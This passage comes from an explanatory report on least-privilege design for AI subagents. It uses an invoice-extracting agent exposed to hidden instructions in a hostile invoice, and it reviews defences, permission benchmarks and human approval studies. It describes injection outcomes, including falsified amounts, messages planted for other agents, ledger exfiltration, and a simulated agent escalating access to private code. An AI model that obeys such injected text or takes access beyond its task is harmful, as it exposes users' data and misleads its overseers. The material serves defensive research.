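**Persistent memory adds writing tools.** The `Read`, `Write` and `Edit` tools that come with persistent memory are for maintaining the subagent's notes, but Anthropic describes no rule that confines them to the notes folder. Whether the subagent can edit other files depends on the session's permission rules. In a session that accepts edits automatically, it could probably change project files without asking. Memory can also preserve hostile text between runs. Claude Code puts up to 200 lines of the notes into the subagent's system prompt at the start of each run, so an instruction that the extractor copied from an invoice could still be there a month later.

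### Whether a prompt can be a security control

Security engineers often say that a prompt is not a security control. The argument has four premises:

1. A security control has to hold when someone is trying to defeat it.
2. An instruction in a prompt has an effect only if the model follows it.
3. The model's behaviour depends on all the text in its context, and an attacker may have written some of that text.
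4. No model reliably follows its prompt when hostile text contradicts it.

If all four are true, an attacker who can get a subagent to read their text has some chance of overriding its instructions, so the developer can't rely on those instructions for security.

Evidence could overturn only the fourth premise. In Shi and colleagues' tests with no added defence, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injected instructions, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o. Newer models may do better. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of success, 40 hostile invoices would give about an 86% chance of at least one success. Adding Progent reduced the attack success rates to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B.

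Rules in code fail too, as the `SELECT` script does. But the script returns the same result for the same command every time, so a developer can find the gap and close it. A developer who rewords a prompt has no comparable way to know that the new wording will work on the next invoice.

Defenders of prompts reply that most errors are accidents. When nobody is choosing the input to make an instruction fail, an instruction that works 99 times in 100 prevents most of the harm. The stopping conditions in the prompt for OpenDev's code explorer fixed one such error. Prompts can also express rules that no simple check could, such as leaving an illegible amount blank. Anthropic's database reader has both a prompt that tells it to refuse requests for changes and a hook as a backstop.

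This reply is right about accidents, but it doesn't challenge any of the four premises. Prompts are a sensible way to improve a subagent's work, but an instruction shouldn't be the only safeguard against a subagent causing a serious loss.

### Limits for the extractor

The extractor's prompt already describes its job and should also include an instruction to treat invoice contents as data. These instructions will probably prevent many ordinary mistakes, but the fortieth invoice is a reason not to depend on them.

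A subagent that reads 40 invoices should have only `file_read` in its tool list, with memory switched off. A person asked to approve all 40 reads would learn little from each request, so the harness should allow the expected calls and refuse the rest without asking. It needs to check the path in each call against a list of the 40 expected paths, written before any agent has read the invoices.

If `file_read` is one of Claude Code's own tools, the shell sandbox doesn't apply to it. The developer could instead run the whole assistant inside a container, or provide `file_read` through a separate MCP server and sandbox that server, which Anthropic's published sandbox software can do. A full copy of the folder would add little protection, since the extractor can't write anyway and the copy would still contain all 600 files. A copy containing only the 40 invoices would limit what the extractor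 could read even if the argument check had a mistake in it.

The hidden text in the fortieth invoice might ask for several things:

| Hidden instruction | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Email the ledger to an outside address | The tool list, which has neither `ledger_read` nor `mail_send` |
| Add the contents of another file in the folder | The argument check, or the copy with only 40 files |
| Report this invoice as $900 instead of $9,000 | Only the prompt, if the model follows it |
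| Put a message to the matcher in the supplier column | Only the prompt, if the model follows it |

The last two attacks need no forbidden tool call. The extractor reads a file and returns a table, as its job requires. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop such attacks, because they work through the agent's text or within the access that the task needs. A check on the table could help, for example by requiring a number in the amount column and a known supplier's name in the supplier column. This would catch the message to the matcher but miss the $900, which is a valid amount.

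## Least privilege for a worker that exists for one task

A harness can restrict the extractor to a list of 40 files only if someone has worked out that it needs those files and no others. Saltzer and Schroeder defined least privilege as the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". When they wrote this in 1975, a program might stay in use for years, and its job included whatever its users might do with it. The extractor only has to read 40 invoices once, and then it stops running.

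### What the principle was for

Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer was working on Multics, a multi-user operating system, and wanted to make its security easier to certify. To certify one component, an auditor had to check every program that could interfere with it. In the core of Multics, any program that used pointers (variables holding memory addresses) could reach any data there, so the auditor had to inspect all of those programs. Removing unnecessary access reduced the number of programs to inspect.

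Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to investigate if someone misuses a privilege. Both benefits apply to agents. If the company's ledger is emailed to a stranger, an investigator can tell from the extractor's tool list that the extractor didn't send it, without reading everything the model produced.

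Saltzer found no serious conflict between least privilege and what Multics needed to do. Most violations seemed to come from short-term programming convenience, which is also a likely reason for leaving a subagent's tool list blank. But the Multics programmers knew what each component was supposed to do, while an orchestrator may not know what a job requires until a subagent is halfway through it.

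### Access by role and access by task

Most organisations grant access by role, which is a collection of permissions such as those a finance clerk needs. People receive permissions only through their roles. According to the US standards agency NIST, this simplifies management because roles are fairly stable, while users and permissions are numerous and change quickly. If 200 clerks each need the same 50 permissions, an administrator who assigns them individually must maintain 10,000 assignments. A shared role reduces that to 250, one for each clerk and one for each permission. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the model in 1992, and NIST's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)* attributes the model's success to lower administrative costs.

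The drawback is that a role has to cover everything its holders might do. A clerk who might need any of the 600 files during the year can open all of them on a day when they need only 40. In *An Authorization Model for Workflows* (1996), Atluri and Huang observed that privileges fixed in advance often outlast the task, and argued that a system should grant and revoke them as the work progresses. They had in mind office and factory processes whose steps someone had clearly defined beforehand.

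Granting access by task is more practical with subagents because the harness already configures each one when it starts, and the task arrives as text that software can read. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies settled for granting access by role because changing a person's access for every task takes too much staff time, but that software can work out an agent's access from its task description in milliseconds.

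Noyan tested this on 100 tasks from a fictional company. Compared with granting every permission, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the access, weighted by risk. Adding limits for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. Removing any permission improves this score, even if the task needs it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Of the 100 tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they needed. The result is good evidence that roles leave a lot of unnecessary access in place, but weaker evidence that software can remove it without also removing necessary permissions.

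A role also can't reflect what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Sending a report to an outside address is fine if the user asked for that, but not if they only wanted an analysis.

Roles are still useful as a permission ceiling that no later grant can exceed. If a clerk can't change the ledger, a subagent working for that clerk shouldn't be able to either, whatever its task description contains. Within that limit, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting an agent's permissions for its current task, not for a persistent identity. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, made a similar point at a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026): "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

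### Need, grant and use

Three sets describe a subagent's access. The need, N, is the access its task requires. The grant, G, is the access it receives, and the use, U, is the access it actually uses. Each member of a set is an operation on a particular object, such as reading one invoice, though counting only tools or only files is sometimes convenient.

An over-grant is access in G but not in N, and an under-grant is access in N but not in G. Two ratios measure how well the grant fits the need:

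precision = |G ∩ N| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|

Precision is the needed access granted divided by all access granted, and recall is the needed access granted divided by all access needed. An over-grant lowers precision and an under-grant lowers recall. The extractor needs one tool and 40 files, so some possible grants score as follows:

| Grant to the extractor | Counting | Precision | Recall |
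|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tools | Tools | 1/8 | 1 |
| All 600 files | Files | 40/600 = 1/15 | 1 |
| 36 of the 40 invoices | Files | 1 | 36/40 = 9/10 |
| 38 of the invoices and 12 other files | Files | 38/50 = 19/25 | 38/40 = 19/20 |

The extractor can do its job with all eight tools or all 600 files, so a developer who tests only whether it works will not notice that it has too much access. Too little access can produce wrong results. Suppose a rule permits only files whose names begin with `2026-03`, and four suppliers name their invoices differently. The extractor then returns a table with only 36 rows, the matcher finds four ledger entries with no invoice, and the finance lead receives four false discrepancies.

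The ratios depend on what the developer counts. An extractor that has only `file_read`, but can use it on the whole folder, has a tool precision of 1 and a file precision of 1/15. The ratios also weight every item equally, so an unneeded payroll file lowers precision only as much as an unneeded invoice from last year. Noyan instead gives each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) also account for time in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, multiplied by the minutes an agent holds the access, so six minutes of write access would count as 18 and twenty minutes as 60.

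A task doesn't always have a single smallest set of needs, because there may be several ways to do it, and the way that minimises one agent's access can make the whole system less safe. If the assistant pasted the text of all 40 invoices into the task message, the extractor would need no tools. But the assistant, which has eight tools, would then have read the hidden instructions in the fortieth invoice.

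### Why use is a poor substitute for need

A developer can see what access a subagent uses much more easily than what access it needs, because the harness can log every call. The developer might therefore run the extractor once with broad access and base next month's grant on the files it opened.

This can grant too much access or too little. The extractor may open files it didn't need, perhaps while looking for the March invoices, or because it followed an instruction in the hostile invoice to read the payroll. In the payroll case, the new grant would include the access the attacker wanted. The log may also miss rare cases. If an invoice refers to a credit note, the extractor may need to read that too, but the log from a month without credit notes wouldn't show this.

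A log of successful calls can't show that the worker was granted too few permissions either. If the enforcement point works, the worker can use only the permissions it was granted, so U is always a subset of G. Refused calls are more informative, but the worker may have made some of them while trying to follow hostile instructions.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's 2023 analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. Much of the other 99% was probably excess, but a permission to restore backups can go unused all year and still be necessary. Parkinson and colleagues propose using the log to start a review. Software would suggest making access permanent if the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks, and removing standing access that the agent hasn't used. The agent's owner would decide, because frequent use doesn't show that the agent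 can safely hold the access permanently.

### The argument for task-level grants

The case for giving each subagent only the access its task needs has three premises:

1. A subagent can't directly misuse access that it doesn't hold.
2. The task reveals the need well enough to set the grant.
3. The refusals that a narrow grant causes cost less than the harm it prevents.

I would put most weight on the word "directly" in the first premise.

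### Harm through other agents

If the extractor has no email tool, no hidden instruction can make it send an email, however persuasive the instruction or capable the model. But it can still do harm through agents that have the tools it lacks.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. An agent that can't read sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access to it. An agent may also influence others that act on its output, as the extractor influences the notifier. Parisel assumes that influence can run both ways between any two agents that communicate, since a subagent's report can affect its parent. On that assumption, if the link scores above a threshold the company sets, the extractor holds only one tool but its reach includes all eight of the assistant's.

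Parisel presents this as a cautious way of finding risky combinations and doesn't claim that every link gives real control. The attacker could get the ledger sent to an outsider only if a cell in the extractor's table misled another model that had a suitable tool. A notifier that can write only to the finance lead couldn't send it to an outsider, whatever the cell contained. Narrow grants for the other agents therefore limit indirect harm too, but checking each grant separately can miss a dangerous combination.

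Three related principles limit agents in different ways:

- Least privilege limits the access that each agent holds to what its own job requires.
- Least autonomy limits what an agent could bring about when its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.
- Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation, such as preparing and approving a payment, so that no single agent can complete it.

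### Needs that appear midway

The second premise fails when nobody can tell at the start what a task will require. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository (project store) that its user can reach. It needs only two of those tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works in each of them, the task needs 2 of 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, a precision of 1/1,000. A token that could only read that repository would be much safer, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code.

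A new grant for each task solves part of this problem. To cover needs that emerge during a task, a system can start with a small grant and let the agent request more. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this to `sudo`, a Unix command that gives a user higher privileges only for a particular command. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) argues for permissions "as transient and specific as the tasks themselves".

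Parkinson and colleagues propose a detailed version. An agent holds a small baseline and borrows anything else for a limited time, up to a permission ceiling set by its owner. With their example settings, it can borrow read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, at a rate of

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the weight of each borrowed permission. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when the agent has had one of the three and 3 when it has had two. The system refuses the third even if budget remains.

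In their example, an agent fixing a build has already read untrusted text, so reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second part of the forbidden combination and raises the cost to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for another six, then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, including a small charge for the repeated request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units.

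An agent that has read hostile text can also request more access. Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent that follows a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtained read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget was too small for a ninth, but a ban on combining private read access with publishing stopped it from publishing anything. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the design, and have not tested whether real models would respond to the budget limits. They also point out that a budget limits how long an agent holds access, but a disclosure can take seconds.

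Expiry has a similar limitation, because withdrawing access leaves what the agent has already read in its context. In the simulation, the system withdrew the agent's access to the private code when the budget ran out, but still refused to let the agent publish afterwards. A subagent that exists for one task has an advantage, since its context can disappear along with its access. However, its report remains in the parent's context, and a one-hour token remains valid after a four-minute job unless something revokes it.

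If the extractor finds a reference to a credit note, it could list the missing file in its report, and the assistant could start another subagent to read only that file. This avoids giving more access to an agent that may have followed a hostile instruction. But an attacker could write "see credit note" beside the path to the payroll file, so the system has to check that the file is a credit note without relying on the extractor's report.

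### The cost of refusals

Refusing access can cost more or less than the harm it prevents, depending on the access. Suppose narrow grants stall one job in five, and each stall takes $5 of staff time to resolve, an average of $1 per job. If misuse of the withheld access would cost $100,000, withholding it is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 1 in 100,000 per job. If misuse would cost $50, the chance would have to be above 1 in 50. A developer can therefore be strict about `mail_send` and more generous about old invoices.

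This calculation assumes that someone considers each request for more access. Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule that must be followed before access a "prescript", and it gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. This helps little if people approve everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped paying attention. People who tire of prompts may also grant broad access to stop them, leaving the agent with more access than a sensible initial grant would have.

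Officials disagree about how much human checking is realistic. According to MeriTalk, Rojas doubted that agencies have the staff to involve a person at every step, and favoured restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop.

Fewer and better requests would help with both concerns. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, the task only involves summarising issues, and the owner receives one request covering 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. They recommend basing the explanation on facts the system holds, such as the task and the access requested, because a hostile instruction could control an explanation written by the agent. The finance lead might approve "the extractor needs one more document", but would probably question a request to open `payroll.csv` during an invoice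 check.

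## Who decides what a subagent needs, and how accurately

Before the extractor can be limited to 40 invoices, someone or something has to list them. When an orchestrator creates subagents as it works, the parent model can choose their access. So can a policy, the user, or a separate classifier that predicts permissions from the task description. Each relies on different information, so their mistakes differ.

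| Decider | Works from | What can mislead it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | The user's request, the workspace and everything it has read so far | Hostile text in its context | A few extra tokens when it creates the subagent |
| Classifier | The task description | A vague or altered description, or a task unlike its training examples | Labelled examples for training, and a short delay per task |
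| Policy written in advance | What its author expected | A task nobody foresaw | Staff time to write and maintain it |
| Policy generated for the task | The user's request and the tools' descriptions | A vague request or a deceptive tool description | Usually an extra model call |
| User | An approval request or a settings screen | An action that looks plausible, or too many requests | Attention and delay |

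### The parent model

The parent model is the obvious candidate to decide what a subagent needs because it already writes the subagent's instructions. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models make this decision. The benchmark has 258 rounds across 41 synthetic scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. In each round the user asks for a piece of work, and a program checks the result. Some files change between rounds, and each workspace has at least eight main folders, some of which are decoys.

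The main agent can take in only text and can't open part of the workspace, so it has to delegate. For each subagent it writes a system prompt and chooses a model, a set of tools and a list of permitted paths. Xiong and colleagues tried twelve models as the main agent and gave all of them the same workers, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 models. Differences between the results should therefore come from how well each model managed its workers. The benchmark measures five things:

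- **Completion** is the share of rounds whose results pass the check.
- **Tool precision** is the share of the granted tools that a subagent used.
- **Workspace precision** is the share of the granted files that a subagent opened.
- **Read-only compliance** is the share of subagents that avoided a particular mistake, in which a worker that should only read receives a tool that can change files.
- **Modality choice** is the share of subagents with a suitable model, so that one chosen for images, for example, did read images.

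A single score combines them:

score = completion × (tool precision + workspace precision + read-only compliance + modality choice) / 4

| Main agent | Completion | Tool precision | Workspace precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 50.4% |
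| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% | 15.3% |

No model reached 50% workspace precision, so even the best granted about twice as many files as its workers opened. Eleven of the twelve scored at least 92% on both read-only compliance and modality choice. The models could follow a clear rule, such as giving no writing tools to a worker that only reads, but they were much worse at identifying the files a job required. Xiong and colleagues also found that broader grants did not improve completion.

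The combined score gives a developer little reason to fix this. If Claude Fable 5's workspace precision had been zero and nothing else had changed, its score would have been 50.8%, still the third highest of the twelve. Perfect workspace precision would have raised the score only to 69.4%.

Xiong and colleagues ran each model through the benchmark once, so small differences between models may be chance. They also note that stronger workers might make up for a careless manager, while weaker ones might force even a careful manager to grant more.

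### Use is easier to score than need

ClawArena-Team's workspace precision is |U| / |G|, which can differ widely from precision against need. For the extractor:

| What happens | Used / granted | Precision against need | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets the 40 invoices and opens them all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It gets 600 files and opens the 40 invoices | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1 |
| It gets 600 files and opens all 600 | 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
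| It gets 36 of the invoices and opens them all | 1 | 1 | 9/10 |

In the third row, a subagent that reads everything gives its parent a perfect result. Some evidence suggests that agents use more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. If ClawArena-Team's workers also read more than they needed, the parents' true precision is lower than the published figures. It could be higher than published if the workers skipped files they should have read.

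The fourth row shows that the ratio of used to granted can't detect an under-grant. Xiong and colleagues separately counted how often subagents tried to open forbidden files. GPT-5.5's subagents averaged 0.48 attempts each and DeepSeek V4 Pro's averaged 5.78, twelve times as many, although the two models had almost the same workspace precision. The count doesn't distinguish subagents that lacked files they needed from those that searched where they had no reason to.

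A more direct way to find out whether a subagent needs a permission is to remove it and see if the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that does this for the rule files that coding agents read, which an attacker can use to make an agent request too much access. A model translates the rules into a list of permissions, and Aletheia then runs the task in a sandbox with one permission removed at a time. If the results pass the task's tests both with and without a permission, Aletheia marks it as unnecessary for that task.

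Applied to the extractor, this test would identify the payroll file as unnecessary, because the table of invoices would be the same without it. But removing one permission at a time can mislead when two permissions can do the same work. A subagent with both `file_read` and `shell` could finish with only one of them, so the test would mark each as unnecessary, even though the subagent needs one of the two. The test also needs many runs and a way to check the result, so it is better suited to measuring how accurate grants are than to setting them while a user waits.

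### Asking a model for the whole list

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares the permissions that models grant with the permissions that tasks need. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks for an agent working in a terminal. For each task, a model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

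Frontier models often left out permissions that the task required and included unused or sensitive ones in the same policy. A model could, for example, give the extractor the payroll file and leave out four of the invoices. A developer can't correct this by telling the model to be stricter, because that might remove more invoices as well as the payroll file.

More reasoning did not solve the problem either. Each model became more consistent in its own type of mistake, with some writing broad policies that exposed sensitive files and others writing tight policies that broke easily. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from asking a model to find everything a task needs and exclude everything else in one attempt.

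They therefore split the job into two steps. The model first works through the task in advance and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether something in the task justifies each entry and whether the entry is sensitive. Success on tasks involving sensitive files rose by up to 15.8% among the models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested. For the extractor, the first step might list the whole finance folder, and the second might cut that to the March invoices and any credit notes they mention.

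### Training a model to grant less

A developer could also train the parent model to choose better, but this requires examples of correct grants. Records of successful jobs are poor examples because they show use, not need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) obtains examples from Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and files that explain how to do a particular kind of work. A Skill for reconciling accounts, for instance, would describe each step, and the steps indicate which tools and files they require. The method has four stages:

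1. A model, GLM-5.2, reads a Skill and writes a task, its input files, and a procedure that specifies the tools and files for each step.
2. An agent does the task by delegating to subagents, using the procedure to decide what to grant. Some of the files are protected, so a bad grant can make a step fail.
3. A model acting as judge, which does not receive the procedure, rejects unsuitable runs.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the remaining runs and train the new model on them, so it has to learn to infer the grants from the task.

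The method produced 4,413 runs, and the judge accepted 2,871. The most common reason for rejection was an incorrect or incomplete result, in 895 runs. In 129, an agent broke the access limits. A second judge, GPT-6 Sol, reviewed 100 of the runs and agreed with the first on 91.

They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and tested them on ClawArena-Team:

| Model | Completion | Tool precision | Workspace precision |
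|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, before | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| 35 billion parameters, after | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, before | 38.8% | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, after | 45.0% | 57.3% | 43.9% |

After training, the larger model's workspace precision is 10 points higher than Claude Fable 5's, although Claude Fable 5 completed far more rounds. Doing the work well and granting access carefully therefore seem to be fairly separate abilities. Ordinary training on agent data didn't improve how carefully the larger model granted access. Training on the same amount of data from two public collections, one about agents working together and one about using tools, reduced its workspace precision to 22.4% and 24.1%.

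In one scenario, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images supported a change to a land boundary. Before training, it gave its image analyst the entire image folder and three tools. After training, it gave the analyst two images, one file of data about them, and one reading tool. The main agent also completed all five rounds, up from four before training.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered for the larger model. Without the written procedure, completion was still 53.5%, but workspace precision was only 38.3%. So telling the agent which files each step needed produced most of the improvement in grants, but not most of the improvement in completion. When the researchers kept the runs that the judge would have rejected, workspace precision fell to 30.5%, below the untrained model's.

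They also deleted the grants from the training examples. Workspace precision fell to 27.0% and completion to 40.7%, both worse than before training. The altered examples taught the model to create subagents without specifying their access, so this isn't a clean test of whether the grants helped.

A larger weakness is that the study relies on ClawArena-Team's measure, the share of granted files that were used. A model that learns to grant fewer files will usually score higher, and the study doesn't report how many needed files the trained model withheld. Task completion rose, which suggests that withholding files was not a serious problem overall, but practice at the tasks could have raised completion enough to hide some cases where it did harm. GLM-5.2 also decided which grants counted as correct, and the researchers did not test its decisions by removing permissions.

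### A separate classifier

Unlike a parent model, a classifier that runs before the agent starts and reads only the task description never encounters the hostile invoice. Noyan trained such a classifier on 500 of the fictional company's 600 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The tasks come from six departments, and each is labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15.

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. Training it took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. For each permission, the classifier gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the task needs that permission. The system grants the permission if the confidence exceeds a threshold, which can be higher for riskier permissions. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that received six examples and no training for this task.

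Where a row in the table below lists three thresholds, they apply to high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk permissions, in that order. Precision is an average over the 15 permissions, and the last column weights each over-grant by its risk, from 1 to 3.

| Classifier | Thresholds | Precision | Tasks missing a needed permission | Over-grant per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8 for all | 0.941 | 27% | 0.42 |
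| RoBERTa-large | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.915 | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.832 | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 for all | 0.895 | 22% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.842 | 11% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.697 | 10% | 2.88 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision should be at least 0.90. No setting met both. At Noyan's recommended setting, the second row, about one task in five would fail or have to wait for someone to grant more access.

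The role ceiling removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. These headline figures look much better, but they also count wrong refusals. Noyan's other figures show how much a perfect system could remove. The weights of all 15 permissions add up to 31. On average, the classifier removed 26.11 of this and granted 4.89, of which 0.53 was over-grant, leaving 4.36 that it granted correctly. A perfect system would have to grant at least these permissions, because the tasks needed them, so it could remove no more than 26.64 of the 31, or about 86%.

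Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the access removed from 84.2% to 84.4%, but the increase came from two tasks, and in both the ceiling removed a permission the task required. The share of tasks missing a needed permission rose from 21% to 23%.

The third part of Noyan's system bans dangerous combinations of access. One rule removes the ability to make web requests from any agent that can also read the company database, except in the data department, whose work requires both. When the rules ran after the classifier, they never applied, because the classifier hadn't granted any forbidden combination. Noyan then tested them without the classifier, as a backup in case an attacker got around it. In three departments, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. In the other three, they removed no access.

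Nearly all those refusals were avoidable, because 56 of the 57 blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair, but the department's role included both. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after an agent has used the other. Noyan did not test this approach, which is similar to the combination ban that Parkinson and colleagues simulated.

Many of the classifier's over-grants came from permissions that were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining risk. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so a classifier that correctly grants it for a task needing harmless records may also expose sensitive ones. When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

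All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study provides little evidence about attacks. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too many permissions if an attacker altered the task description. The orchestrator writes a subagent's task description, perhaps after reading a hostile document. The classifier's permissions also cover whole operations, such as reading files, so something else would still have to select the 40 invoices the extractor may read.

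### Policies and where they come from

A policy can be more specific than this, but its author needs information about the task. Systems that generate policies automatically get this information from several places:

- **The service's own permissions.** MiniScope reconstructs the hierarchy of permissions that a service offers through OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account. It can then choose a low level that covers the necessary calls, without a handwritten policy.
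- **The agent's instructions and code.** SkillScope analyses the possible actions in a Skill as a graph and replays them to find which ones a particular task requires. AgenTRIM works out which tools an agent has from its code and past runs, then filters them at each step.
- **The situation when the agent acts.** Conseca has a model generate a policy at that moment and checks the proposed action against it.
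- **The user's request.** PAuth works out the particular operations that the request implies.

OAuth permissions usually cover a type of operation, so MiniScope could probably limit the notifier to sending email, but not to particular recipients. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) makes the same criticism of OAuth, using the example of a bank transfer. An agent that needs to send $100 to Bob receives permission to make transfers in general. Under PAuth, the user's request authorizes only that transfer.

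Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AgentDojo. The agent completed every ordinary task without additional permissions. Each attack added an unwanted operation to an ordinary task, and PAuth raised a warning every time. These results are encouraging, but they depend on requests that clearly determine the operations. A request such as "Deal with whatever the supplier wants" lets the supplier choose them. PAuth also wouldn't catch a notifier that emails the finance lead an incorrect amount, because the user did ask for that email.

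*MasDrift* (2026) describes a defence that, like Progent, starts from the user's request before outside text can influence the policy. A separate agent uses the original request and the list of available tools to write exactly one rule per tool. Each rule limits the tool's scope and sets whether the tool is available for the current request, only after approval, or never.

But a request for the whole task gives little information about its parts. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for a task can't give two agents different authority. The user asked for an email, so a policy for the invoice check has to allow `mail_send`. If the same policy applies to all three subagents, the extractor can send email too. A policy written for the extractor alone would avoid this, but it would depend on the orchestrator's description of the extractor's job.

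One reasonable way to combine them is to use the user's request to set a limit on access before any agent reads anything, then let the orchestrator choose only narrower access for each subagent. Progent's method for comparing policies could confirm that each choice is narrower. A hostile document that influenced the orchestrator could then cause a bad choice within the limit, but could not raise the limit.

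Policies also become outdated. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) argues that a rule can allow a call even though the evidence behind it is no longer current. If the finance lead changes jobs after someone writes the notifier's rule, the harness will still enforce the rule as written, even though the address is now wrong.

### The user

Asking the user seems safest, because they know what the task is for. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, but this rate is little evidence of their judgment. An experiment to measure how well people decide has to include actions they should refuse.

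In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

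The group with rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. Its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points) and 14.5 points lower than with the reviewing model. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

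The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved many of the excessive actions when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

Deciding case by case did not work especially well either. At four rules each, 140 rules imply a group of 35 people, who faced 245 excessive actions in total. About 40% of these were blocked. The people who approved every action individually had a block rate 20.1 percentage points higher, so they still let about 40% of the excessive actions through. They had only 18 decisions to make, so fatigue is unlikely to be the full explanation. To refuse an action, a user has to recognise that the task doesn't need it, which is hard to tell from a plausible email or purchase. However, the participants' own money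 and data were not at risk, and people might be more careful with their own accounts.

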